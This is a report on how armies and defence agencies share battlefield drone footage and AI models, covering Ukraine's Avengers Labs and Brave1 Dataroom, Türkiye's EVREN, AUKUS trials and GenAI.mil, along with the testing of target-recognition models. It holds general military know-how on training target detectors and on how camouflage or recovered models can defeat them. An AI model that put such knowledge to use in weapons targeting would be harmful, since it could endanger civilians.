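Training data is hard to gather even within one army. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air, which record many terabytes a day. But the footage varies in quality and often sits in separate units and databases. Russia is further behind. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian armed forces, told the same outlet that their data systems are a "patchwork" that mostly serves senior commanders.

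An engineer who develops AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, and goes by the name Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that good labels matter far more than a good model. But labelling takes a lot of work. Label Your Data, a company that labelled aerial images for Ukrainian military drones, reports spending more than 2,000 hours on more than 20,000 objects, or about six minutes each. At that rate, five million objects would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 people working for a year. Software can now draw many of the boxes for people to correct, but even a tenth of those hours would occupy a ten-person company for nearly three years.

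Firms therefore work with less data. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets collected from their own battlefield operations or from social media, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Small models suit the cheap chips on small drones, and engineers can retrain them quickly. Social media is a poor source, though, because people tend to post dramatic hits and leave out the hours of empty fields that a model needs to learn to tell tanks from other things. American developers also use satellite images and mock-up targets.

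### What pooling is meant to change

Small firms stand to gain the most from shared training data. Suppose 40 firms each need the same 50,000 labelled objects, and each object takes six minutes to label. Working separately, the firms would spend 200,000 hours in total, whereas labelling the objects once for a shared pool would take only 5,000.

A shared pool can also help buyers compare products. If one firm reports that its software finds 92% of vehicles and another reports 85%, a buyer can't tell which is better, since the first may have tested only on clear days in July. Testing both on the same pictures, which neither firm has seen, gives a fair comparison. Whoever runs the pool has to limit the number of attempts, because a firm that submits 200 versions of its model can pick the one that happens to suit the test.

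The third hope is that sharing will get data to developers faster. When an opponent fields a new drone, the first unit to film it can send pictures to every developer instead of just the one it works with.

Developers still need images that match their task. Another National Guard developer, known as Jack, told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, from far away differs from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres. To be useful, a pool therefore needs labels detailed enough for firms to pick out the right few thousand images.

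### Ukraine's two platforms

News reports sometimes confuse Ukraine's two separate platforms, the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs (also called Avengers AI Labs). According to the ministry's announcements, Avengers Labs gives foreign partners access to millions of frames, but UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, attributed this to the Brave1 Dataroom.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
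|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Government rules adopted in March 2026 |
| Main purpose | Drones that intercept other drones | Uncrewed systems of all kinds |
| Contents | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds | 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft |
| Technology | Software from the American firm Palantir | Built by the defence ministry's innovation centre |
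| Ukrainian users | More than 100 firms by June 2026 | More than 30 firms by September 2026 |
| Foreign users | The launch invitation was for Ukrainian firms | Up to 12 British firms invited |

The Dataroom belongs to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for defence start-ups. Firms must pass a security check to use it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Its pictures cover different weather, times of day and sensor types, the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

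Avengers Labs draws mostly on DELTA, the system in which Ukrainian forces share their picture of the battlefield. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has already used the archive to train a detector that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The detector finds "70% of all enemy targets in real time", according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Nobody can count targets that both people and software missed, so the figure presumably means 70% of those that somebody eventually found. The announcement does not mention false alarms.

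Five million frames may be less data than it sounds, because a camera recording 25 frames a second produces that many in about 56 hours, and most neighbouring frames are almost identical. Variety matters more than the number of frames, and the archive looks strong on variety. In March the ministry said its millions of frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026)), or a few hundred frames per flight at most.

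In its announcements, the ministry does not say who labels the frames or how often a second person checks them. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, told the think tank CEPA that everything is "carefully tagged and classified". This tagging lets a firm building an interceptor request thousands of frames of Shaheds from different angles, without frames of tanks or trenches.

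### How a firm gets in

*Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters, summarises the rules for Avengers Labs, which the Ukrainian government adopted as Resolution No. 310 on 12 March 2026. A company writes to the defence ministry with details of its management and proof that it meets the criteria. The ministry has 30 days to review the letter. If it approves the company, the two sign an agreement covering where and for how long the company may use the platform, confidentiality, subcontractors and the ministry's right to check compliance.

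Shared training data is available to existing defence suppliers, companies that the state considers critical to the armed forces, and firms on an official register of bidders and contractors. The rules exclude firms under sanctions, firms with owners or managers tied to Russia, and firms operating in occupied territory. Access is free for Ukrainian firms, though a start-up without a contract has to complete some paperwork first.

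Three products tested on the platform were in use at the front by September, according to the ministry's statement in RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. That is a respectable start for a scheme about six months old, but the statement does not name the products, and their developers may have begun work long before gaining access.

### Does the data leave Ukraine?

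Firms bring their models to Avengers Labs and train them on the platform, which is meant to release only the trained models and not the images. Asters reports that the rules expressly forbid direct access that would allow anyone to copy, extract or transfer the underlying material. The trained model is also a military product, so sending it abroad requires permission from Ukraine's export-control agency.

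A secure environment does not have to be in Ukraine. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine has cloud systems based outside the country. Russian missiles are less likely to hit a foreign data centre, but the host country's laws apply to it.

The ministry can restrict access to its own archive, but it does not control every recording of the war, and some Ukrainian footage has already gone abroad by other routes. In June 2025 Britain and Ukraine signed a three-year pact under which battlefield data would go to British defence factories, according to the trade site C-UAS Hub. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that the Virginia company Enabled Intelligence was adding labelled thermal video from Ukraine to the datasets it offers governments and businesses. The company drew this collection from half a million hours of drone footage.

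### The opening to British firms

On 24 August 2026, President Zelensky and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. On 25 September, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs. The ministry is especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The British firms cannot download the dataset. They work with anonymised data, which Ukraine releases after a delay to protect troops who are still fighting.

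Officials in London called this the first time Ukraine had opened its wartime data to another government. Livingstone is more careful, saying that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the platform on which it trains models.

British and Ukrainian teams had begun some work before September. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) lists three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, in pilot projects. One project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that can protect military bases, and perhaps later airports and prisons. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that Britain is also considering using the Avengers data for "decision support and target identification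 functions".

### A summer model in winter

The value of this data depends on how closely it resembles what the aircraft will encounter. When the two differ, a model can make mistakes even though its software is working correctly, a common problem called distribution shift. For example, engineers might train a recogniser on summer pictures, in which lorries are mostly dark rectangles on pale tracks or grass, and the model comes to rely on that contrast. After a snowfall, the lorries' roofs are as white as the ground and the darkest shapes are hedges and wheel ruts, so the model misses lorries and marks hedges as lorries.

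An average score can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose the test set has 900 lorries in summer and 100 in snow, and the model finds 855 of the summer lorries and 40 of those in snow. It scores 89.5% overall but only 40% in snow.

Engineers can largely fix this by adding labelled winter pictures, and last year's pictures will do because snow doesn't change. Camouflage is harder to deal with because opponents change it on purpose. Russian crews fit cages, improvised armour and other structures to their vehicles, and CEPA warns that a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank modified this way. CSIS reports that recognition software can sometimes identify targets despite camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye, but needs constant updates to stay accurate.

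Drone designs on the Ukrainian front change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub. If developers need four weeks to collect and label pictures of a new design, retrain the model and install it, the model is up to date for only two weeks in every six. Holding back new footage for two weeks for security would use up that time too. Delaying footage to protect Ukraine's troops therefore makes the archive less useful against the newest threats, although it hardly matters for tanks that have looked the same for years.

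### From one war to another

Much of Ukraine's footage shows farmland, rows of trees and Russian equipment. Footage from a British aircraft over the Norwegian coast would show fjords and ships, and footage from an American one over the western Pacific would show mostly water. Objects also look smaller from higher up, so a tank that fills a quarter of the picture from a small quadcopter may be only a few pixels wide from a jet.

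Misidentifying people is a more serious problem. Most civilians have left the Ukrainian front line, so training data collected there contains few farmers, buses or children, and almost everyone in it is a soldier. A model trained on that data could label civilians in a crowded city as infantry. To correct this, engineers would need pictures of civilians from places like the one where the aircraft will fly, rather than more pictures of soldiers.

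Some of the data should transfer well. A Shahed drone looks much the same over Kyiv as over the Persian Gulf, where, according to CEPA, more than 200 Ukrainian personnel have helped allied states defend themselves against Iranian air attacks. For other targets, engineers can start with a model trained on Ukrainian data and adjust it with a smaller set of local images, but they still have to retest it on local images.

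### Synthetic data

Developers can generate synthetic data instead of collecting more footage. An engineer puts a three-dimensional model of a lorry into a simulated landscape and produces thousands of images with different light, snow, height and camouflage. The software records where the lorry is in each image, so nobody has to label the images by hand, and they don't reveal anyone's real position. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* names synthetic data as a subject for joint research between Britain and Ukraine.

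A model trained on synthetic images may learn the simulator's quirks, such as shadows that are too crisp or snow that is too clean, and then do badly on real video. The images also leave out anything their designers have never seen, such as a tank with a cage on top. Synthetic images are therefore best for filling known gaps, such as a familiar vehicle in rare weather, and are a poor substitute for real images in the final test.

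### Training across sites

A second alternative, called federated learning, lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Google introduced the method in 2016 and used it to improve phone keyboards without collecting what people typed. Armed forces could use it too.

1. A coordinator sends the same model to each country.
2. Each country trains it on its own pictures, which stay where they are.
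3. Each sends back only the changes to the model's weights.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more influence to countries with more pictures, and sends out the new version. The cycle then repeats.

Suppose one country trains on 30,000 pictures, which raises a particular weight by 0.2. Another trains on 10,000, which lowers the same weight by 0.1. The coordinator raises the weight by (30,000 × 0.2 − 10,000 × 0.1) / 40,000 = 0.125.

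This arrangement suits allies who will not share video, but it makes mistakes harder to find. If one country labels every tracked vehicle a tank and another separates tanks from personnel carriers, the model learns from contradictory labels, and no one can look at all the images to find the cause. The weight updates can also reveal secrets. In 2019, researchers at MIT showed that they could sometimes reconstruct training images from them. Engineers can add random noise to the updates to make this harder, but that makes the model somewhat less accurate.

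Ukraine's system of bringing the models to the data is simpler than training across sites, and its staff can inspect and correct everything in one place. It works only because one country holds most of the data the others want. Several NATO members with small archives of their own would have more reason to train across sites.

### Privacy and the consent of units

The people in the videos did not agree to appear in them. According to UNITED24 Media, the footage includes soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid drones. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) lists human behaviour among the patterns developers want models to recognise. Ukraine says it anonymises the data to protect its own troops, but anonymisation done for that purpose may do little for Russian soldiers or for civilians.

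A limit on what firms may do with the data is a more realistic safeguard than consent, because no army will ask an enemy for consent. The British pilot project with fibre-optic cables is a good argument for such a limit, since it is meant to protect bases from "protestors" as well as hostile actors. The Ukrainian data in that project may be only vibration recordings, which are much less intrusive than video. But data from a war is still helping to monitor protest in a country at peace, and that deserves a separate public decision.

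Ukrainian units have little choice about sharing data, and they also have an incentive to do it. Under a government scheme, they earn points for confirmed kills and destroyed equipment, and exchange the points for drones and other gear. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister, told Reuters in August 2025 that it encourages units to kill more and to share data. Units had received about 500,000 drones through the scheme in a year.

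The points incentive may bias the data, because units have most reason to upload clear hits and much less reason to upload footage of a missed shot or a tractor mistaken for a launcher. Recognition models need examples of these mistakes to avoid being overconfident. Sending reconnaissance video to DELTA automatically and awarding points for useful failures would both reduce the bias.

### Leaks and commercial advantage

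One large archive is a more attractive target for spies than a hundred small ones. Keeping the files on a closed platform reduces the risk, but the trained models still go to the front, where the enemy can recover them from crashed drones. An opponent with a working copy of a model could test which camouflage defeats it. Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on board, which CSIS expects to slow copying significantly. The later discussion of testing covers the risk that someone slips false data into the pool.

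Access is also worth money, because the dozen British firms that the ministry chooses will be able to advertise models trained on real combat data, unlike their competitors. The ministry could reduce this advantage by publishing its selection criteria and letting firms outside the group submit models for testing on the same pictures. Ukraine's licences are non-exclusive, so they do not prevent this. Türkiye tries to get data from firms by offering credits to those that contribute to its EVREN platform.

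### Bargaining over access

Ukraine treats its archive as a diplomatic asset. In 2025 Fedorov called it "priceless" and one of the "cards" his country could play with its allies, a reference to President Trump's remark to Zelensky that he had none. The investor Deborah Fairlamb told Euromaidan Press that much of the archive's value comes from constant updating. That value will probably fall once the fighting stops, which gives Kyiv a reason to make deals now.

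Britain is offering Ukraine access to its universities, researchers and technology companies. It may also have offered missile information as part of the exchange. Shortly before the signing, Burnham announced that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information about British components of the SCALP, a long-range missile. DroneXL (2026) presents this as part of what Britain gave in return. The UK government mentions the agreement and the missile information in the same press release but does not say that one was given for the other.

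Under the UK government's text, the declaration "does not create legally binding obligations" and each side keeps sovereignty over its own data, so either government could withdraw. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the arrangement would strengthen "sovereign capability here in Britain". It will strengthen British skills, but a firm that cannot download the pictures cannot retrain its model on them at home, and a model for recognising Russian equipment may need new pictures every few weeks. If Kyiv closed the platform after a quarrel or a change of government, British forces would keep their existing models, but these would become less accurate as Russia modified its equipment.

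## How do shared model libraries and sector-wide platforms work?

Ukraine's Avengers Labs lets firms train models on one army's footage. Türkiye's EVREN supports more steps, from labelling images to running finished models, but relies on its users for much of the data. On 27 September 2026, SSB announced that EVREN was open to defence firms, technology companies, academics, entrepreneurs and students.

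### From labelling to a running model

A small firm that wants software to find cracks in runways could build it on EVREN. An engineer would log in through e-Devlet, the Turkish state's website for citizens, upload photographs, mark the cracks with EVREN's labelling tool and send the training job to a pool of shared processors. SSB's statement, carried in Güneş's *Milli yapay zeka platformu EVREN kullanıma açıldı* (2026), lists three kinds of image work. Detection draws a box round each object, segmentation marks its exact pixels, and classification gives the whole picture one label. According to Uludağ University's *EVREN Platform* (2026), users can also test, publish and operate their models on the platform.

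EVREN also runs 11 open-weight large language models. A firm can connect its own program to them and let EVREN's software pick a model for each request. This kind of routing usually saves computing power, because a small model can answer easy questions.

Users pay in credits instead of money. They earn credits by uploading data sets, labelling data or sharing trained models, and spend them on training models or running the language models. To attract users, SSB waived the credit charge for language model requests until 1 November 2026.

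Universities had access about three months before the public launch in September. In June, Uludağ offered its staff and students starter credits valid until the end of July, and Hacı Bayram Veli University (2026) posted a nearly identical notice four days later.

### Six minutes a day

EVREN has 64 Nvidia H200 processors, according to *EVREN*, an Anadolu Ajansı opinion article by Abdulvehab Ejupi of the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. If they run day and night, they provide 1,536 processor-hours a day (64 × 24).

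The number of users grew quickly. SSB's statement gave 7,500 active users, TRT Haber's *Milli yapay zeka platformu EVREN 8 bin kullanıcıyı aştı* reported more than 8,000 on the same day, and Ejupi gave a figure of about 15,000 on 1 October. If 1,536 hours a day were shared equally, each person would get about 12 minutes with 7,500 users and about six minutes with 15,000.

Six minutes is plenty for someone who only wants to question a language model. If a processor serving many people at once produces 1,000 words a second, it produces 360,000 words in that time. Training takes far longer. If adapting a small vehicle detector takes two processor-hours, one attempt would use about 20 days of a user's equal share, and engineers usually need more than one.

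Most users don't use the platform every day. If one in 20 does, each of those 750 people gets about two hours, enough for that training run. None of these reports defines an "active" user, and all the counts date from when language-model requests were free, so many of the users counted may have come to try a free chatbot and never trained anything.

Large language models also need a lot of memory. Each H200 processor has 141 gigabytes. Running a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 1,000 gigabytes, so it occupies eight of EVREN's 64 processors. SSB did not name its 11 models in the statement, but if they take two processors each on average, 42 are left for training.

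SSB plans to add Turkish language, image and voice models, but EVREN is too small to train a competitive language model from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.3 million processor-hours to train the smallest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on H100 chips, which calculate about as fast as the H200. The same job would occupy all of EVREN for more than two years. Turkish developers will more likely adapt a foreign open-weight model or wait for more hardware.

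More hardware may become available. SSB wants to manage processors at several sites as one pool. The national AI plan for 2026–2030, which took effect in August, includes a "GPU for Everyone" programme for researchers and small firms and a target of at least one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030. EVREN's 64 chips draw about 45 kilowatts at full power. With servers and cooling the total is perhaps 100 kilowatts, about a ten-thousandth of that target. The Swedish centre that Saab partly owns has 18 times as many chips. EVREN is useful for teaching and prototyping, and a small firm without its own processors could do real work on it, but it cannot provide enough computing power for a whole defence industry.

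### Does military work run on EVREN?

There is no public evidence that anyone does classified work on EVREN or has trained a model there for a military UAV. *Türkiye launches defense-focused AI platform EVREN* (2026), Anadolu Agency's English report of the launch in Daily Sabah, calls the platform defence-focused, which is true of its owner and purpose. However, most of what SSB has described would be equally useful to civilian organisations such as hospitals or farms.

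The public service is very unlikely to be used for classified work. Students also use it, people reach it over the internet, and an e-Devlet login proves a user's identity but not their security clearance. SSB emphasises that EVREN processes requests and answers in Türkiye, which keeps them off foreign cloud services. But even on servers in Türkiye, classified files must be protected from other users and hackers.

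Large defence firms have their own systems. Mahmut Almas, a director at the defence electronics company ASELSAN, said at a trade fair that the company's engineers now use its own open-source language models in a closed environment, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka ve güvenlik alanının geleceği SEDEC 2026'da masaya yatırıldı* (2026). The article does not mention EVREN, so it is only indirect evidence of what firms keep off the shared platform. SSB could also run a separate, closed copy of EVREN for secret work, though it has not announced one.

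Unclassified UAV work on EVREN is much more plausible. Its image tools suit drone video, and a student could train a vehicle detector on published aerial photographs. A defence firm could then copy the detector to a closed network, retrain it on secret footage and test it there. The improved version would have to stay on that network. If firms work this way, EVREN's open library will fill up with starting points for military models but won't receive the finished ones.

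### SAYZEK and its students

SSB also runs a talent programme called SAYZEK, the Defence Industry Artificial Intelligence Talent Cluster. Its aims include mapping available skills, bringing civilian innovation into defence and making better use of shared infrastructure and laboratories (Sırt, 2025, *Türkiye harnesses AI to power defense industry*). EVREN fits the last of these aims well.

SAYZEK's academic thesis programme is a joint scheme with Türkiye's Council of Higher Education (TRT Haber, *SAYZEK Akademik Tez Programı başvuruları başladı*). In 2025–26 it accepted final-year undergraduates and master's students, alone or in teams of up to three, who worked with their academic advisers (Balıkesir University, 2025). For 2026–27 SSB opened it to third-year undergraduates for the first time, with applications due by 8 October (Haberler, *3. sınıf lisans öğrencileri SAYZEK-ATP'ye ilk kez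 başvurabilecek*, 2026).

Haliç University (2024) posted a list of defence AI topics that students might work on, probably for this programme. One project would find short, safe routes for military units. Another would help a ship's crew respond faster to a fire alarm, when they have to cut off the airflow and seal the ship. A third would warn of equipment faults, recommend spare parts and record why the software gave each warning.

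These subjects suit a thesis because a student can make progress on them with simulated or unclassified data. The programme may matter more to the industry than EVREN's processors, since a firm can rent computing power but needs years to train an engineer. A thesis also produces a model whose author may leave within months, so the model needs a description that someone who finds it in a library two years later can understand.

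### What a library has to record

A trained model is a file of numbers, and reading them doesn't show where the training pictures came from or whether the model works in snow. In 2019 researchers at Google proposed "model cards", short documents that describe a model's intended use and its performance under different conditions. A defence library needs similar but stricter records. The example below shows what one might contain for an invented vehicle detector.

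| Record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.3, adapted from a named open-weight model, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Two firms test different files under the same name |
| Origin of data | 40,000 aerial photographs of central Anatolia, taken from May to September; students labelled them and a second person checked one in ten | A user flies it over snow |
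| Test results | Finds 91% of vehicles in summer; no winter test; three false alarms per 100 pictures | A buyer assumes that it works everywhere |
| Permitted use | Research and mapping; the licence for the photographs rules out sale | A firm builds a product that it cannot legally sell |
| Owner | A named university laboratory, with someone responsible for corrections | Nobody repairs a known fault |

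The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single number in the model changes the code, so an engineer can confirm that the model on an aircraft is the one the testers approved.

The version record should also list the models and data sets that a model was built from. Suppose a laboratory discovers that one of its data sets labels ambulances as military lorries. Three models were trained on that data set, and other firms adapted each into four more, so 15 models may have the fault. If the records are complete, the library's staff can find all 15 in minutes. Otherwise they have to ask every user, and some will have forgotten where their model came from.

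A model library can record a model's permitted uses more easily than it can enforce them. If a student trains a model on photographs licensed only for research, nothing in the model file prevents a company from using it in a drone. The library can refuse downloads to unsuitable users, but once someone has the file, only contracts, inspections and the law can restrict its use.

SSB invites EVREN's users to share trained models, but its launch statement does not specify what records must accompany them or who owns a model that a student trained on state-owned processors. Automatic routing also needs records, because EVREN's software may send the same question to different language models on different days. A firm can then reproduce an answer only if EVREN logs which model and version produced it.

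### Why a stored model does not run on every aircraft

A firm can often replace one language model with another by changing a line or two of code, because a program sends the model text and gets text back. A model for an aircraft is harder to replace because it has to fit a particular camera, chip and set of flight software.

A model built for one camera may work poorly with another. Suppose engineers built a detector for pictures 640 pixels wide, and a new aircraft's camera produces pictures 1,920 pixels wide. Shrinking each picture to fit reduces a lorry from 40 pixels across to about 13, and the detector may miss it. Cutting the picture into tiles preserves the detail but gives the onboard computer at least three times as much work. A model trained on colour video may also fail on thermal images, in which a warm engine is bright and a painted marking disappears.

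To fit a shared model on an aircraft's chip, engineers may have to store the model's numbers less precisely, which can make it somewhat less accurate. They may also need to convert the model's file, because different makers' chips run different software. ONNX, a format that Microsoft and Facebook introduced in 2017, makes conversion easier but doesn't guarantee that the model will run fast enough. If an aircraft needs ten answers a second and its chip can produce only two, the model is useless on that aircraft even if the answers are right.

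The model's output also has to be in a form that the aircraft's other software can use. One detector might give the corners of a box in pixels and the label "truck", while the mission software needs a map position and a code number for the vehicle type. A mismatch can be dangerous because the software may run without an error message and put the truck in the wrong place on the map.

A common interface fixes details in advance, such as the picture format, units, vehicle codes, timing and what happens when a model returns no result. Connecting ten models to six types of aircraft could take 60 separate adaptations without a common interface, but takes only 16 with one, because engineers adapt each model and each aircraft type once. They still have to test every combination they intend to fly.

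The NATO standard for controlling different firms' drones from one station does not specify how to connect a model that detects vehicles. The US Air Force has gone further and owns a reference architecture, a set of rules for connecting mission software to its new combat drones. This makes it practical to buy the software and the drones separately. A government that wants a working model library should probably agree on the interface before it buys many processors. The interface costs less, but it requires rival manufacturers to give up some control over their aircraft.

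### Exchanging models in flight

Australia, Britain and the United States have shown that uncrewed aircraft can share AI models when the countries' engineers prepare for it together. The second part of their security pact, AUKUS, covers technologies such as AI. In April 2023 the pact's AI and autonomy working group, about 70 people, held a trial at a British airbase. Brookes's *AUKUS Pillar II* reports that the teams exchanged AI models between uncrewed aircraft and retrained models during flight, which the governments called world firsts.

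The exchange required the countries to agree on at least some of the details above, since one team's model had to work with another team's camera and computer. Exchanging models in this way is harder than putting a file in a library, and the trial is good evidence that allies can share models between their aircraft. However, Brookes's report has no figures on how accurate the models were before or after the exchange, or how much preparation each aircraft needed. Seventy specialists preparing for one trial can also solve problems that a normal squadron could not.

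In-flight retraining generally begins when an aircraft's camera picks up something the model handles badly, such as vehicles under unfamiliar netting. People then label a few new examples, a computer on the aircraft or nearby adjusts the model's weights, and the aircraft switches to the new version. This could save weeks against an opponent who changes camouflage often.

Fast updates leave little time for testing. A model that learns from 50 pictures of netting may get worse at recognising uncovered vehicles, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Before switching to the new version, the crew could run it on a fixed set of 500 stored pictures. At 50 pictures a second, this test would take ten seconds and catch a large drop in accuracy on familiar objects. It would not show whether the new version also marks a farmer's netted greenhouse as a vehicle, unless the set included such greenhouses.

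### American services for a whole department

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's largest shared AI service, is a website where roughly three million military and civilian staff can use commercial language models for unclassified work. Staff use finished models, which the companies maintain, to draft documents, summarise reports and analyse files, rather than training their own models for uses such as detecting vehicles from a drone. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later arranged to add models from xAI and OpenAI. More than a million people had used it by February 2026.

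The Pentagon has also tried to share the tools for building models. In 2021 its AI centre opened the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud service on which military teams could develop AI without setting up their own systems. Almost three years later GTRI (2024), Georgia Tech's applied research institute, still listed the Pentagon among organisations that relied on time-consuming methods to develop and test machine-learning models. GTRI was promoting its own MLOps platform to the Pentagon, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. Even so, some teams were evidently not using the shared platform.

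| | EVREN | AUKUS trial | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | Data, labels, models and processors | Models for uncrewed aircraft | Access to commercial language models |
| Who takes part | Firms, universities and students | About 70 government specialists | Pentagon staff |
| Training | Yes | Yes, including during flight | No training of aircraft models |
| Models on aircraft | None announced | Yes | No |
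| Scale | About 15,000 users in October 2026 | One trial in 2023 | More than a million users by February 2026 |

A ministry that wants AI on its aircraft can learn most from the AUKUS trial, even though it was by far the smallest of the three. A chatbot used by a million people doesn't help fit one country's model to another country's camera, although it may save a great deal of office time. EVREN could help with this if SSB added a common interface and a few aircraft computers for users to test their models on, but SSB has announced neither so far.

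### Why firms may keep their best models

A shared library is most valuable if firms contribute good models, but the firms with the best models have the least reason to share them. A drone maker that wins contracts because its software finds more vehicles would give competitors that advantage by sharing its model. It may also worry that the model could reveal something about secret training images, or that people will blame the firm if someone else misuses the model.

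EVREN's credits are unlikely to change this calculation. Suppose a firm spent $300,000 developing a model, and an hour on a comparable processor costs $3 to rent elsewhere. The firm would need credits for 100,000 processor-hours to recover its costs, equivalent to using all of EVREN for 65 days. Its competitors would still have a copy of the model after it had used the credits. Companies with their own closed systems, such as ASELSAN, have the least need for credits.

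Students and small firms have more reason to share models than large firms do, because they lack processors and often have no product to protect. Large firms will probably share old models, or general ones that help attract recruits. Even a detector that is two generations old may save a start-up several months.

SSB buys most of the equipment these firms make, so its contracts are a stronger tool than credits. When it pays a firm to develop a model, it can require the firm to deposit a copy with full records and give the state the right to let other contractors use it. The firm would probably ask for a higher price, but a moderate premium would often be worth paying because the state could otherwise end up paying several firms to develop the same detector.

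A firm could instead let others use its model on the platform without downloading the weights. They would send it pictures, get answers back and pay a fee for each use. This wouldn't help an aircraft that has to work without a data link, but it would suit analysts on the ground. A firm could also submit a model for comparison without giving it away. Britain is developing its AI Model Arena for this kind of use.

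Pooling works best for something that every firm needs but none can sell. Turkish text is a good candidate, because a drone company can help digitise it without giving up a competitive advantage. Arif Furkan Mendi of HAVELSAN said at the trade fair where Almas also spoke that open-source models are less accurate in Turkish than in English, mainly because there are too few Turkish sources to train on. HAVELSAN is working with the Turkish Language Association to digitise more.

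### Do credits reward quality or volume?

SSB has said what earns credits, but neither its launch statement nor the university notices give the prices or describe any quality checks. The prices will largely determine what people upload.

If EVREN pays per image, the easiest way to earn is to upload video, since ten minutes can contain 15,000 nearly identical frames. Users could also upload data sets that are already public. Both would make the library look bigger without improving any model.

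Labelling has the same problem. If one student draws 150 careful boxes in an hour and another draws 600 careless ones, the careless student earns four times as much when paid by the box. The platform can discourage this by mixing in pictures with known correct labels. Suppose each batch contains ten of these pictures and a student passes with at most one mistake on them. Someone who labels 98% of pictures correctly passes about 98% of the time, while someone who gets 70% right passes about 15% of the time. Paying only for batches that pass would then make careful work more profitable.

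EVREN could reward models for how much they improve on the best existing one, measured on a hidden set of test pictures. A model that finds 3% more vehicles would earn a lot, while a renamed copy would earn nothing. This would favour popular problems that already have a test set over rare but useful ones, such as recognising a damaged bridge. Giving part of the reward only when another organisation reuses the model would help correct this, though SSB would have to watch for friends who download each other's models to collect it.

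SSB also has to limit the number of credits. EVREN has 10,752 processor-hours a week. If 15,000 users each earn enough credits for one hour, the credits cover about 40% more time than EVREN has in a week, and users will have to wait, spend more credits per hour or use their credits before they expire. A firm with a deadline may then rent processors elsewhere, and a student who labelled pictures for a week to earn an hour of computing will be less willing to do it again.

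Figures on how many shared models a second organisation has reused, and how many of those a firm then put in a product, would be more useful for SSB to publish than the number of users, which is a poor measure of whether the shared libraries and platforms are working.

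## How are shared models tested, and how can they fail?

A firm that takes a model from a shared library also takes any faults the model's developers missed. The firm's own tests may find them, but whoever runs the library also needs to know which products would fail together if the model were faulty.

### Six steps of testing

Engineers start with a specific claim and look for evidence for and against it. For example, they might claim that a vehicle detector finds 90% of lorries in daylight from 200 metres up. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for American defence AI, organises the process around such claims.

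1. Define the use. The team writes down the heights, light, weather and camera that the claim covers, and what the aircraft should do outside those conditions.
2. Test on unseen data. Testers who did not build the model run it on pictures that its developers have never had.
3. Simulate. Software produces thousands of flights with fog, broken cameras or lost links. This finds many faults cheaply, but a pass is only as good as the simulator.
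4. Fly. The team installs the model on the real aircraft and tries it with the crews who will use it.
5. Monitor. Once the aircraft is in service, crews report the model's mistakes and check that they are still flying in the conditions from step 1.
6. Retest after each update. The team repeats the old tests as well as running new ones, because a correction can damage something that used to work.

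Weapons also need a legal review, which belongs with the later discussion of human control.

### How many trials are enough?

An air force that wants to be 95% confident that its landing software fails on fewer than 1% of flights needs about 300 test flights without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of *n* successful flights in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 flights. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of flights needed, so a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000. If one flight fails, the team needs about 470 flights in total, with no second failure, to reach the same confidence.

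At four flights a day, 300 test flights take 75 days. The test flights also have to resemble the flights the aircraft will make later, so 300 landings in still summer air are very poor evidence of how it will land in a January crosswind. Changing the software restarts the count, at least for everything the change could have affected, so a developer who updates a model every month would never finish. Teams therefore do most of their testing on stored pictures and in simulators, and use flights to check that the results hold in the air.

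### Why most alerts can be wrong

Searching for rare objects produces many false alarms, as in the earlier search for lorries, and test results can hide this. Suppose an aircraft films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. A recogniser that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everything else produces 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900). Only about a third of its 293 alerts are correct.

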